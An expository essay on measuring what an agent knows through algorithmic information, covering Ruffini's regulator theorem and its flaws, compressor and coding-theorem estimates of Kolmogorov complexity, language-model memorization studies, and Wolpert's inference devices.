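In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper whose title states its conclusion: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator responds to the states of a system to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby measured its success by the Shannon entropy of the outcome, where lower is better.

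If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with different actions that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the action that leads to the more common one. So in a best regulator, all the actions used in a given state lead to the same outcome. The simplest best regulator uses only one action per state, which makes its action a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

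Ruffini reports that critics found the definitions of "model" and "good" too loose and doubted that the proof establishes the claim in the title. A function from states to actions can be trivial. If one action leads to the same outcome in every state, the simplest best regulator always takes that action and ignores the state. Judging regulators by low entropy also favors any predictable outcome, including a room that is always freezing. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* mentions an online request for a rigorous proof that had gone unanswered for five years, though it describes the actual result as neat and the mathematics as uncomplicated. The theorem also needs a probability distribution over the system's states, because it uses entropy.

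Control theory has a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in the mid-1970s. It applies to controllers that perfectly cancel every disturbance of a given kind, even if the controlled system differs slightly from its specification. If the system is linear and its laws do not change over time, such a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

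A heated room loses heat at a constant rate on a cold day. A controller that responds only to the current error would switch the heater off as soon as the temperature was right. An integrator, which adds up past errors, can keep the heater at the necessary power even when the current error is zero. Its constant output is a copy of the disturbance, which here is the constant heat loss. To cancel a disturbance that varies as a sine wave, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency. This internal model principle requires a specified class of disturbances, but not a probability distribution over them. Similar results for nonlinear systems need further assumptions.

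### Ruffini's theorem

Ruffini wanted a version that makes no assumption of linearity and applies to a single run. In his setup, the programs W (the world) and R (the regulator) exchange signals for N steps, and every program receives N at no cost. The world produces a string called the readout, which the regulator receives. Let x be the readout with the regulator on, and y the readout when a null regulator that sends only zeros takes its place. The gap is

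D = K(y) − K(x).

R counts as a good regulator if D is positive, meaning that it makes the readout simpler.

Ruffini illustrates this with a home thermostat. The world consists of the room, the heater, the weather, the occupants and the schedule of desired temperatures, and the readout is a log of the indoor temperature. With the thermostat on, the temperature rises and falls in a regular pattern, so the log has a shorter description than it would with the heater off. A simple on/off thermostat has no integrator and never holds the temperature exactly constant, so it fails the standard of the internal model principle. Ruffini still counts it as a regulator, and argues that its rule contains a very compressed model of the world, including that heating warms the room and that the room responds slowly.

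His main theorem concerns the probability of a particular pair of programs, given x and the complexity of y:

P(W,R) ≤ C × 2^(I(W:R) − D),

where C is a constant. The proof has five steps:

1. Give every program p a prior probability of 2^−|p|. Observing x rules out the programs that do not print it, and the others keep their relative weights. The posterior probability of a remaining program is therefore 2^−|p| / m(x).
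2. By the coding theorem, m(x) is about 2^−K(x). A program that contains the shortest description of W and R, and fixed instructions for running them together, has K(W,R) bits plus a constant. Its posterior probability is therefore 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)), up to a constant factor.
3. Replace K(W,R) with K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R), which is the definition of mutual information rearranged.
4. The world's program prints y when it runs with the null regulator, so K(W) is at least K(y) minus a constant.
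5. The exponent is then at most K(x) − K(y) − K(R) + I(W:R) = I(W:R) − D − K(R), up to a constant. Since K(R) is never negative, one can drop it.

Ruffini uses this bound on one pair to infer a bound on all pairs that share little information. He states that I(W:R) is at most D − k with probability at most C′ × 2^−k, for another constant C′. A regulator that removed 1,000 bits from the readout would almost certainly share nearly 1,000 bits with the world.

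Ruffini also applies the coding theorem to the two readouts to show that m(x) is about 2^D times m(y). On this basis, he says that a regulator with a persistent gap behaves as if its goal were to minimize the complexity of the readout. He calls this an interpretation and does not claim that the regulator calculates K or contains a separate planner. The equation compares two strings and holds regardless of why one is simpler.

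### A regulator that presses one button

Suppose a loudspeaker plays a patternless recording of a million bits, and the regulator's program only presses the mute button. Then y is the recording, x is silence, and D is about a million bits. If the program is 20 bits long, the regulator can share at most about 20 bits of information with the world.

Ruffini accepts that a regulator can sometimes silence its world while sharing almost no information with it. In one of his examples, the last line of the world's program multiplies a complicated quantity u by the regulator's output, so a regulator that sends zeros silences the world. The comparison with the null regulator excludes this example, because the null regulator also sends zeros and there is no gap between the two runs. But if the last line multiplies u by one minus the regulator's output, the null regulator leaves u unchanged and a regulator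 that sends ones silences the world. Ruffini grants that even a gap between the two runs cannot prove shared information in a single case, and claims only that exceptions are exponentially unlikely.

His bound on one pair is correct for the loudspeaker. It limits the probability of the pair to about 2^(20 − 1,000,000), but the probability is this small because the world is complex, whatever the regulator shares with it. To see this, one can restore the term that the last step of the proof dropped:

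P(W,R) ≤ C × 2^(−D − [K(R) − I(W:R)]).

The quantity in square brackets can fall below zero by at most a constant, so no pair can have a probability much above 2^−D, however much information its two members share.

A second regulator contains a copy of the recording and plays it inverted, so that the two sounds cancel. It shares about a million bits with the world, so I(W:R) − D is close to zero and Ruffini's bound imposes no penalty on this pair. The pair's actual probability is still about 2^−1,000,000, the same as with the mute button up to a constant factor, because describing the world and the regulator together takes about a million bits in both cases.

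The quantity in brackets is approximately K(R|W), the number of bits needed to describe the regulator given the world. The posterior is therefore higher for regulators that are easy to describe once the world is known. These include the copy of the recording, because the world already contains the recording, and the mute button, because it is simple.

### From one pair to all pairs

The probability that the regulator shares little information with its world is the sum of the probabilities of all such regulator-world pairs. Ruffini bounds the probability of each pair but not their sum. There are roughly 2^1,000,000 recordings of this complexity, and each belongs to a different world with a mute button. Each pair has a probability of roughly 2^−1,000,000, but together they can account for a substantial share of the total probability.

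A short calculation confirms this. Suppose we know that x is silence and that y has complexity b. For each possible y, one pair consists of a regulator that presses a mute button and a world that otherwise prints y. Its prior weight is at least 2^−(b+c), where c is a constant. All the pairs that produce silence with the regulator on and this y with it off have a combined weight of at most about m(y), which is 2^−b up to a constant factor. The mute-button pairs therefore have at least a fixed fraction of the weight for every y, and so of the total.

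The fraction does not shrink as b grows. Ruffini's bound on the sum requires it to shrink to 2^−(D−20), up to a constant factor, so the bound is false for large gaps.

Someone who had run both experiments would also know more than the complexity of y, because they would have the recording itself. Ruffini explains that his posterior uses only x as an observation, and that the off-run merely supplies a lower limit on K(W). If one treats both readouts as observations, the same reasoning as in his first two steps gives

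P(W,R | x,y) = 2^(K(x,y) − K(W,R)), up to a constant factor.

For the loudspeaker, K(x,y) is about a million bits, and so is K(W,R), whether the regulator is the button or the inverted copy. The penalty of 2^−D therefore disappears. The two regulators have comparable probabilities, and the choice of universal machine determines which is more probable. So observing the gap does not show whether the regulator knew the recording.

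The thermostat has the same problem. Suppose it records the temperature every minute for 90 days, and regulation saves one bit per reading. The gap is then about 130,000 bits. A rule such as "heat below 19.5 degrees and stop above 20.5" might take a few hundred bits, so the thermostat's program can share at most that many with the world. A change of universal machine can matter for a quantity this small, so it is hard to say whether the shared information is positive at all.

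The journal version of Ruffini's paper, published in February 2026, keeps both the theorem and the bound on the sum. It also suggests finding agents in systems such as the Game of Life by trying many boundaries and choosing the regions with the largest gaps. This would give Flint a rule for drawing the boundary, but a region that acted as a mute button could score higher than one that held a detailed map. The method also needs a definition of switching a region off, since emptying its cells and freezing them could give different gaps. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) extends the approach by defining agents in general, from language models that use tools to cells that follow chemical signals, as regulators that rely on a model.

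### When control does require shared information

One can learn nothing about the loudspeaker's recording from silence and the first regulator's instruction to press a button. But someone with the second regulator's program can recover the recording by inverting the sound that regulator played.

This difference leads to a result that holds for every pair and needs no prior over programs. Given R, a program can print y by first printing x and then adding whatever is still missing. Therefore

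K(y|R) ≤ K(x) + K(y|x,R), up to logarithmic errors.

Subtracting both sides from K(y) shows that R shares at least D − K(y|x,R) bits with y. A short program can compute y from W, so by Levin's law R shares at least as many bits with W, up to a constant. Hence

I(W:R) ≥ D − K(y|x,R), up to logarithmic errors.

For the mute button, K(y|x,R) is about a million bits, as large as the gap, so the button need not share any information with the world. The regulator that cancels the sound must share about a million bits with the world, because its K(y|x,R) is close to zero.

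Ruffini's appendix contains two related results for worlds without a mute button. The first assumes that a short program can reconstruct the regulator from the world and the readout. In that case

I(W:R) ≥ K(R) − K(x), up to logarithmic errors,

so a complex regulator that achieves a simple readout must share most of its information with the world. The second result concerns worlds in which every possible sequence of signals from the regulator produces a different readout. If the signals are random, the chance that the readout is at least d bits simpler than its length is at most 2^(1−d). For 20 bits, this is about one in 500,000.

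Under Ebtekar and Hutter's limit, Maxwell's demon can similarly remove only as many bits of entropy from a system as it has bits of information about that system. This limit depends on physical laws that never turn two different states into the same state. Pressing a mute button doesn't violate those laws, because it simplifies only the readout and leaves the recording inside the loudspeaker.

Ruffini's regulator also has no source of information about the world except the readout. Noise-canceling headphones, by contrast, have a microphone that picks up the noise before they cancel it, so their program only has to invert what the microphone detects. This program shares almost no information with an hour of street noise. The headphones' memory shares information with the noise, but it needs to hold only a fraction of a second of sound. An agent can therefore remove far more bits from a readout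 over an hour than it knows at any moment. For such an agent, the string *a* must describe the memory as well as the program, and the result depends on when one takes the snapshot.

### A prior that expects shared information

Ruffini describes his results as "distribution-free". This is true of the gap and of his definition of a model, because neither requires assigning probabilities to the weather or other disturbances. But his theorem is about probabilities, which come from the universal prior over programs.

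That prior favors shared information before anyone has switched the regulator on, because it makes a pair of programs 2^I(W:R) times as probable as independent draws would. The factor of 2^I(W:R) in the theorem comes from this prior. Independent draws would give the mute button's pair a weight of about 2^−1,000,020 and the inverted copy's pair a weight of about 2^−2,000,000. The gap would then be overwhelming evidence for the mute button.

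*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a universal prior always links agents to their environments in this way. Its authors describe an agent by its policy π, the rule by which it chooses actions, and describe everything else by an environment ν, which produces the agent's observations and may contain other agents. If w is the prior, they define the degree of structural similarity between the two as

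S(π,ν) = log [ w(π,ν) / (w(π) w(ν)) ].

The degree of similarity between a policy and an environment has the same form as algorithmic mutual information written in terms of the universal prior. It is zero for every pair exactly when policies and environments are independent under the prior. By the theorem, some pairs have an arbitrarily high degree of similarity under any universal prior, whichever machine defines it.

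The proof uses environments that imitate the policy. At each step, the policy and the environment each choose between two main options, and each of the environment's options has the same probability as the policy's corresponding action. Adding a fixed number of bits to any program that generates a history containing the policy's actions then turns it into a program for the environment. The longer program reruns the original until it reproduces the history so far, reads off the next action and translates it into an observation.

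The pair's weight is therefore at least a constant α times w(π), and by the same argument at least a constant β times w(ν). Substituting these into the definition gives

S(π,ν) ≥ log(αβ) − log w(π,ν).

There are infinitely many such pairs, and their weights add up to at most 1, so some weights must be extremely small, and for those pairs S is extremely large. A second theorem extends this to policies and environments that use the same subroutines in different ways, as long as one can work out the subroutines from the behavior of either.

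Such similarities can have a common origin, as with organisms that share genes or AI systems built from the same model. They can also arise when different agents find the same solution to a problem. In either case, an agent that models itself as part of the world can treat its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two identical agents each give some initial probability to a universe in which the other always makes the same move as it does. They defect at first, but each round in which their moves match makes that universe more probable to them. If its initial probability is high enough, both switch to cooperation after a finite number of rounds and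 keep cooperating. The agents share all the information in their programs from the start, although neither controls the other.

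## What do compressors and language models measure instead?

To put a number on what an agent knows, we have to replace K with something a computer can calculate, because no program can calculate K for every string. The proof of this resembles an old paradox, which Bédard illustrates with the phrase "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase has only nineteen syllables, so no number can fit it.

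To turn the paradox into a proof, suppose a program of 10,000 bits could calculate K. A second program could use it to calculate the complexity of each string in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. Besides the original 10,000 bits, the second program would need only a few instructions and 20 bits for the number one million. A program of little more than 10,000 bits would then print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

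The same argument rules out weaker tools. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) shows that no program can give the correct complexity on an infinite set of strings, even if it gives no answer for the rest. *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (Bauwens and Blinnikov, 2020) shows that no program can supply guaranteed lower bounds on K that grow without limit. This limits what anyone can prove about knowledge. An agent cannot know more bits than its state contains, so a proof that it knows a million bits would also prove that its state has a complexity of at least about a million bits. A 10,000-bit program that makes no mistakes cannot prove this for any agent.

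### Approaching K from above

Upper bounds are easier to find. A program can calculate one of them, the time-bounded complexity K^t(x), which falls to K(x) as the time limit t grows. But the calculation is extremely slow, and Grünwald and Vitányi point out that in general nobody can tell whether the current estimate is good. After any fixed number of steps, the estimate is too high by more than any given amount for infinitely many strings. *Approximate computability of Kolmogorov complexity* (2019) shows that no algorithm can estimate complexity to within a constant, even one allowed to fail on a vanishing share of strings.

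Vitányi describes algorithms that quickly produce a fairly short list of programs guaranteed to include one almost as short as the shortest program for x. No algorithm can always pick that program from the list, since doing so would give K to within a constant.

Upper bounds on K do not give an upper bound on mutual information, because the formula K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y) subtracts a term. Overestimating K(x) or K(y) raises the result, while overestimating K(x,y) lowers it.

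### File compressors

A simple substitute for K(x) is Z(x), the length of x after compression by a program such as gzip. Since the decompression program can restore x from the compressed version, K(x) is at most Z(x) plus the length of that program. Replacing K with Z gives Z(x) + Z(y) − Z(xy) as an estimate of the information x and y share, where xy is the two files joined together.

The best-known method of this kind measures distance instead of shared bits. Its ideal version is the normalized information distance,

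N(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

This distance is close to 0 if a short program can turn each string into the other, and close to 1 if they have nothing in common. *Normalized Information Distance* (Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a photograph and its negative, which are very close because inverting every pixel turns either one into the other.

By the chain rule, the numerator is about K(x,y) − min{K(x), K(y)}. In *Clustering by Compression*, Cilibrasi and Vitanyi put a real compressor in place of K, which gives the normalized compression distance:

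NCD(x,y) = [Z(xy) − min{Z(x), Z(y)}] / max{Z(x), Z(y)}.

Researchers used a compression-based distance to sort files into a tree of related groups without telling the program what to look for. Such distances have since been applied to genomes, music and other data.

The practical success comes with no guarantee. On a suitable universal machine, N always lies between 0 and 1, so a constant estimate of 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2. Bauwens and Blinnikov prove that no algorithm whose successive estimates only fall, or only rise, can guarantee a smaller error.

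Simple files show how gzip can go wrong. It saves space by replacing a repeated passage with a reference to an earlier copy, but it searches only the previous 32 KB. The table gives approximate sizes in kilobytes.

| Files x and y | Z(x) | Z(y) | Z(xy) | Shared, according to gzip | Shared, according to K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20 KB file and a copy | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A random 100 KB file and a copy | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
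| A random 20 KB file and its negative | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 KB of binary digits of π and a copy | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | almost 0 |

When gzip reaches the second copy of the 100 KB file, the matching passage is always 100 KB back, out of range. It therefore detects no similarity between the two identical files, and their compression distance is about 1, the same as for unrelated files. A better compressor would fix this case. *Information Distance* (2012) reports that comparing mitochondrial DNA sequences with themselves gave distances between 0.002 and 0.006 with the compressor PPMZ, but between 0.5 and 1 with gzip. Gzip worked well for books.

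The negative, a copy of the coast map with every 0 and 1 swapped, is a more serious problem for measuring knowledge. Unlike algorithmic mutual information, gzip's estimate depends heavily on how an agent's memory encodes the world. Judged by gzip, an agent that stores the negative seems to know nothing about the coast. So does an agent that stores the map as a compressed archive, because the archive contains few passages from the original.

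Gzip overestimates the shared information for the digits of π because it cannot detect that a short program would print them. Vitányi defends the use of compressors by assuming that natural data contain no such mathematical constructions, only regularities that a good compressor finds. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) argues more specifically that ordinary compressors should give reasonable estimates for systems with little computing capacity, but not for systems that produce many pseudorandom patterns. Vitányi's assumption is plausible for a coastline or a genome, but much less so for a computer's memory, which may hold encrypted files and the results of long calculations.

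This assumption does the work of an observer's prior. A code that assigns Z(x) bits to x corresponds to a distribution that gives x the probability q(x) = 2^−Z(x), so

Z(x) + Z(y) − Z(xy) = log₂ [ q(xy) / (q(x) q(y)) ].

The estimate is therefore pointwise mutual information under a prior that the compressor's programmers built in. Gzip's prior gives higher probability to files in which strings recur within 32 KB. This prior is written down in full, unlike a person's beliefs, and anyone with the same version of gzip can check the result.

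### Tables built from small machines

Compressors are of little use for very short strings because the file format's overhead can exceed any saving. Hector Zenil proposed an alternative, now called the coding theorem method, which is to run a huge number of small Turing machines (simple abstract computers) and count how often each string appears among their outputs. If D(x) is the fraction of halting machines that output x, the estimated complexity of x is −log₂ D(x). The method is based on the coding theorem, which links a string's complexity to its probability under the universal prior.

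For machines with up to four internal states, researchers know the longest any of them can run before halting, so they can safely stop every machine that runs longer. The resulting tables cover only strings of about a dozen bits.

Vitányi objects that the coding theorem holds only up to a constant. The constant includes the length of the description of a complicated decoding machine, which he estimates at far more than 100 bits, while the complexities in the tables are below about 20. The constant could therefore be much larger than the complexities themselves. He concludes that the method is suggestive but that nobody can prove it correct as it stands.

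Other evidence is mixed. *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity* (Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz, 2024) applied the method to programs in a high-level language instead of small Turing machines. The results did not always correlate with those from simpler machines, which suggests that some models of computation require many more programs before the frequencies settle. But the estimates correlated strongly with an upper bound on K.

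The block decomposition method extends the tables to longer strings. It cuts a string into short blocks and adds up

BDM(x) = Σ [ table value of b + log₂ n_b ],

where the sum runs over the different blocks b and n_b is the number of times each occurs. The logarithm makes repeated blocks cheap.

The formula leaves out the order of the blocks. A random string of a million bits contains about 83,000 blocks of 12 bits, but only 4,096 different blocks are possible, so each occurs about 20 times. Even if every table value were 50 bits, the total would be about 220,000 bits, less than a quarter of the string's complexity. The method thus gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on K.

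Its estimate of mutual information can be just as misleading. Two unrelated random strings of a million bits each contain nearly all of the same 4,096 blocks. Joining the strings doubles the number of times each block occurs but adds no new table values. The 4,096 blocks have a total probability of at most 1, so their table values average at least 12 bits. The formula therefore gives at least 60,000 bits of mutual information, although the strings share almost none.

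The prior here is the choice of machines to run. It is harder to rig than gzip's prior because a machine with four or five states has no room to store a fact about a particular agent or its world. But the reliable part of the table covers only very short strings, such as 0110 and 1100, for which Kolmogorov considered the whole question meaningless.

### Codes for a class of models

A third approach is to assume that the data come from a source in a chosen class of models. *A Safe Approximation for Kolmogorov Complexity* (Bloem, Mota and colleagues, 2014) constructs a computable estimate of K for that class. The probability that the estimate is off by more than k bits falls exponentially as k grows.

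A mixture of models shows how such a guarantee can work. Let P₁, P₂ and so on be the models in the class, give each a weight wᵢ so that the weights add up to 1, and define

q(x) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(x), κ(x) = −log₂ q(x).

A program that can calculate q can also use the corresponding code, so K(x) is at most κ(x) plus a constant. To bound how far κ(x) can exceed K(x), suppose the data come from Pᵢ. Since q(x) is at least wᵢPᵢ(x), κ(x) is at most −log₂ Pᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ. If a string has a program more than k bits shorter than −log₂ Pᵢ(x), then Pᵢ(x) is less than 2^−k × 2^−K(x). The sum of 2^−K(x) over all strings is at most 1, so the total probability of such strings is below 2^−k. Therefore, κ(x) exceeds K(x) by more than k − log₂ wᵢ bits with probability below 2^−k.

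For example, the class might contain all biased coins, with the bias given to a few decimal places. The mixture then estimates the complexity of a million real coin flips very accurately. It also assigns about a million bits to the first million binary digits of π. The guarantee still holds, because a coin would almost never produce those digits. It does not cover data from a program that calculates π.

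Measuring shared information requires a class of models for pairs of strings. If the agent and the world are independent under every model in the class, and the weights are independent too, then q(x,y) = q(x)q(y) and the estimate is zero for every pair. Whoever chooses the class therefore decides which relationships can count as knowledge. Vitányi considers the approach sound but notes that Bloem and colleagues did not apply it to any concrete class.

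### What a language model has memorized

A language model is also a compressor. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a code. If the model gives a text x probability p(x), the code for x takes about −log₂ p(x) bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used this code length to measure how much a model "knows" about its training data.

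They needed a definition that applied to one trained model and one text, which ruled out Shannon mutual information, and that did not depend on how someone had trained the model. They therefore defined the total memorization of a text x in a model a as

K(x) − K(x|a),

which is Thompson's formula with the trained model as the region. Their proof that this roughly agrees with Shannon's measure on average relies on the theorem by Grünwald and Vitányi that relates the two.

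Total memorization includes things a model can work out from general knowledge. If the training data contain the question "What is 2^100?" and the answer 1267650600228229401496703205376, a model might give the answer because it remembers it or because it can do arithmetic. Morris and colleagues separate the two with a reference model r, which represents the general patterns in the data. They call

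K(x|r) − K(x|r,a)

unintended memorization, and count the rest of the total as generalization. If the reference model can do the arithmetic, the answer takes few bits given r, so a can save little more.

In practice, they replace the first term with −log₂ p_r(x), the code length under the reference model. For the second, they use whichever model gives the shorter code. Unintended memorization then becomes

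max{ 0, log₂ [ p_a(x) / p_r(x) ] }.

### Training on random strings

To find out how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained models on data with no general patterns. Each sequence had 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token took 11 bits and each sequence took 704. The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers trained each model for a million steps and repeated every combination of model and dataset with five random seeds.

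The models memorized small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total they memorized stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete sequences. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. When the researchers changed the length of the sequences or the size of the vocabulary, their formula predicted the total with an average error of less than 2 percent.

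Random strings also remove much of the uncertainty about the sign of the error. Almost every random sequence has a complexity of about 704 bits or slightly more, though nobody can prove this for a particular sequence, so the first term of K(x) − K(x|a) is nearly known. The model's code length can only overestimate the second term, apart from a constant for the decoder. The measured memorization is therefore almost certainly a lower bound on the algorithmic mutual information. Morris and colleagues add that the capacity should also be treated as a lower bound because training may not find the best possible parameters.

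The true algorithmic figure could be much higher. If someone can repeat the training run exactly, a short program containing the training code and random seed can compute the model from its dataset, so K(a|x) is small. By the symmetry of information, nearly all the complexity of the parameters is then information about the dataset. Each 16-bit parameter could share up to 16 bits with the data, including low-order digits that hardly affect any prediction. Using those digits to learn about the data might require training on every possible dataset and checking which ones produce exactly the same parameters.

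As in the factoring problem, the algorithmic measure counts information that nobody could extract. The 3.6 bits are closer to usable information because they include only what improves the model's predictions when someone runs it.

### From random strings to text

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from the internet, after removing duplicates. Memorization first rose with the amount of text, then fell as the models began to learn general patterns. With large enough datasets, the models completed passages they had trained on no more often than passages they had never seen. The researchers concluded that these completions came from generalization, though many other studies would have counted them as memorization.

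Morris and colleagues also predicted how well someone could tell whether a particular text had been in the training data. The predictions were mostly accurate for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. For models trained on far more data per parameter, as is now common, such attempts should do no better than guessing on an average text. If 3.6 bits per parameter also applies to a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the model could memorize only about 0.002 bits per token on average, though it could still memorize a few passages in full. They caution that their results may not carry over to other datasets, architectures or training methods.

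Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested both the figure and the explanation. They applied the same method to small models that had to memorize random answers to short questions, and measured only about 0.785 bits per parameter. They then trained models on division modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, the answers to half of all possible questions would take about 43,000 bits to store if they were random, but a short program can calculate them all.

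In Song and Ye's experiments, some models learned the rule immediately despite having room to memorize every answer, whereas Morris and colleagues had suggested that models start to generalize only after memorization fills their capacity. Song and Ye's explanation is that small models take longer to memorize random answers than to learn the rule, so they generalize first. Larger models memorize faster, and can learn the training answers long before they learn the rule. A model's capacity therefore does not show which information it will store.

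Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity is proportional to size. They argue that earlier researchers trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. They trained their own models on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", repeating each fact up to 40,000 times. Across datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the number of facts that a one-layer model could learn perfectly grew exponentially with its width, the number of values it uses to represent each token.

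This result doesn't mean that a few parameters can hold unlimited information. The scaling excludes the embedding table, which stores a separate list of values for every token. In these experiments the vocabulary, and so the table, grew with the number of facts. The other parameters grew only with the square of the width, so with a fixed number of bits each they could not hold exponentially many random facts, and much of the information must be in the table. A similar caution applies to a theorem that Basareh and colleagues cite, by which about √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. N random yes-or-no answers contain N bits, so each parameter would have to hold about √N bits.

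Researchers also disagree about how to use the figure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier studies and estimates models' unknown parameter counts from their factual knowledge. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the space available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, because general knowledge takes up much of the capacity and training methods discourage pure memorization. On that view, a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter only when it has nothing else to learn.

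A model trained on random data may learn something general as well as storing the data. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that models trained to memorize random sequences need fewer repetitions to memorize new ones, and that large models can memorize one after seeing it once. This faster memorization doesn't change how many bits the original sequences contain.

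### Whose prior does the reference model contain?

The researchers know the distribution of the random strings because they created it, but they take the distribution of text from a reference model, so that model's training data serve as an observer's prior. Most of the passages that one of Morris and colleagues' models had memorized best contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce an entire Japanese passage from a single token. A reference model trained mainly on English gives such passages low probability, which leaves many bits to attribute to memorization. Training the reference model mainly on Japanese would raise the probability of the Japanese passages and reduce the number of bits attributed to memorization.

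*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) shows how much measured memorization depends on the reference. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained while the original model stays unchanged. In one test, the original model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, assigned high probability to ordinary language, so it needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence that contained only 704 bits of information. In the run with the most data, training an adapter reduced this to about 840 bits, even for sequences outside the training data, because the adapter had learned the random distribution that the tokens came from. But no training sequence fell below 704 bits, so the adapter's measured memorization was zero. With the original model as the reference, the same adapter would have scored about 228 bits per sequence, including sequences it was not trained on.

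The choice of reference model can at least be inspected. If someone publishes the model or describes its training data, others can repeat the measurement or see how a different reference would change it. This is harder with an observer's private expectations.

For an artificial language, the true source can serve as the reference. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained models on strings from a known grammar. Encoding a string takes 35.4 bits with no knowledge of the grammar and 20.9 bits with perfect knowledge of it, so the grammar accounts for 14.5 bits. Anything a model saves beyond that on a string it was trained on is memorization. Nobody has such a grammar for internet text, so the amount of memorization measured there depends on which reference model the researchers choose.

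## What do rival definitions use in place of a prior?

Using a compressor or a reference model brings back a prior through the choice of a code. Other definitions use no codes or programs and are based on the agent's ability to answer questions, the effect of information on its survival, or correlations in someone else's model of the world. Each still needs something from outside the agent, though not always a probability distribution.

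### Answering questions

In Wolpert's theory, an agent knows a fact only if it can correctly answer questions about it. He describes the agent by its behavior across a set U of possible histories of the universe. For the computer that looks for an object in one of eight places, U might contain every physically possible history in which someone asks it a question such as "Is the object in place five?" and it answers yes or no. Three functions pick out the relevant facts about each history u:

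- Γ(u) is the quantity in question, here the object's place.
- X(u) is the setup, meaning the question the computer receives and the state of any instruments it uses.
- Y(u) is the computer's answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no.

Wolpert calls the pair (X, Y) an inference device. It infers Γ if for every possible value γ there is a setup x such that, for all u in U,

if X(u) = x, then Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

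For each of the eight places, some setup of the computer must guarantee a correct answer about that place. Observation, prediction, memory and control all fit this pattern, though a prediction comes before the event and a controller's setup can influence the quantity itself.

The definition contains no probabilities, but it depends on which histories someone includes in U. Wolpert gives a minimal example with three histories:

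| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

Setup 1 always gives the correct answer to "Is Γ equal to 1?" Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where "no" is the correct answer to "Is Γ equal to 2?" The device therefore infers Γ. If we add a fourth history, d, in which the setup is 2, the answer is no and Γ is 2, then setup 2 no longer guarantees a correct answer. Setup 1 cannot replace it, so the device no longer infers Γ, even if the actual history is a and nothing about the device or its surroundings has changed.

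Wolpert acknowledges that U embodies any prior knowledge behind the claim that an agent can observe or predict something. An observer who saw someone carry the object into the left half of the container could leave out of U every history in which it is on the right. If an observer is certain where the object is, Γ has only one value, and the definition does not apply because it requires at least two.

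Epistemic logic, in which an agent knows whatever holds in every world it cannot rule out, requires a similar choice. The economist Robert Aumann's version partitions U into cells of histories that the agent cannot tell apart. Observers who assign different probabilities to the same possible histories will agree about what the agent knows, which is an advantage over Shannon's measure. Observers can still disagree about what the agent knows if they disagree about which histories are possible.

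Leaving out probabilities also makes the standard strict. A sensor fails if it gives a wrong answer in even one far-fetched history in U, just as it would if it were often wrong. Wolpert has a version that allows for errors, but it requires a probability distribution over U.

### The moon rock and the thermometer

If a partition is based on the temperature of a rock on the Moon, epistemic logic implies that the rock knows whether it is in sunlight. Wolpert considers this a defect, because a rock cannot answer questions. His definition requires an inference device to be able to answer both "Is the rock in sunlight?" and "Is the rock in shade?" correctly, which rules out the obvious way of treating the rock as a device. If the rock is warm exactly when it is in sunlight, and warmth counts as yes, its temperature gives the correct answer to the first question but always the wrong answer to the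 second.

However, the rock does meet the formal definition under a more contrived choice of X and Y. Suppose it contains a magnetic grain that can point up or down at any temperature, and let the grain's direction be the setup. Warmth counts as yes when the grain points up, and cold counts as yes when it points down. The rock then correctly answers the question about sunlight in the first setup and the question about shade in the second. Wolpert concedes that the definition is very permissive and even counts answers that are right by accident. To exclude rocks, someone has to decide which physical variables count as questions and answers.

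Wolpert requires more than inference for knowledge. A device could infer the color of the sky by always arranging to be asked about a color the sky does not have, and answering no. To know the color throughout a set of histories W, the device must also answer yes about the true color and no about every other color when those questions come up in W. The rock with the magnetic grain also passes this test.

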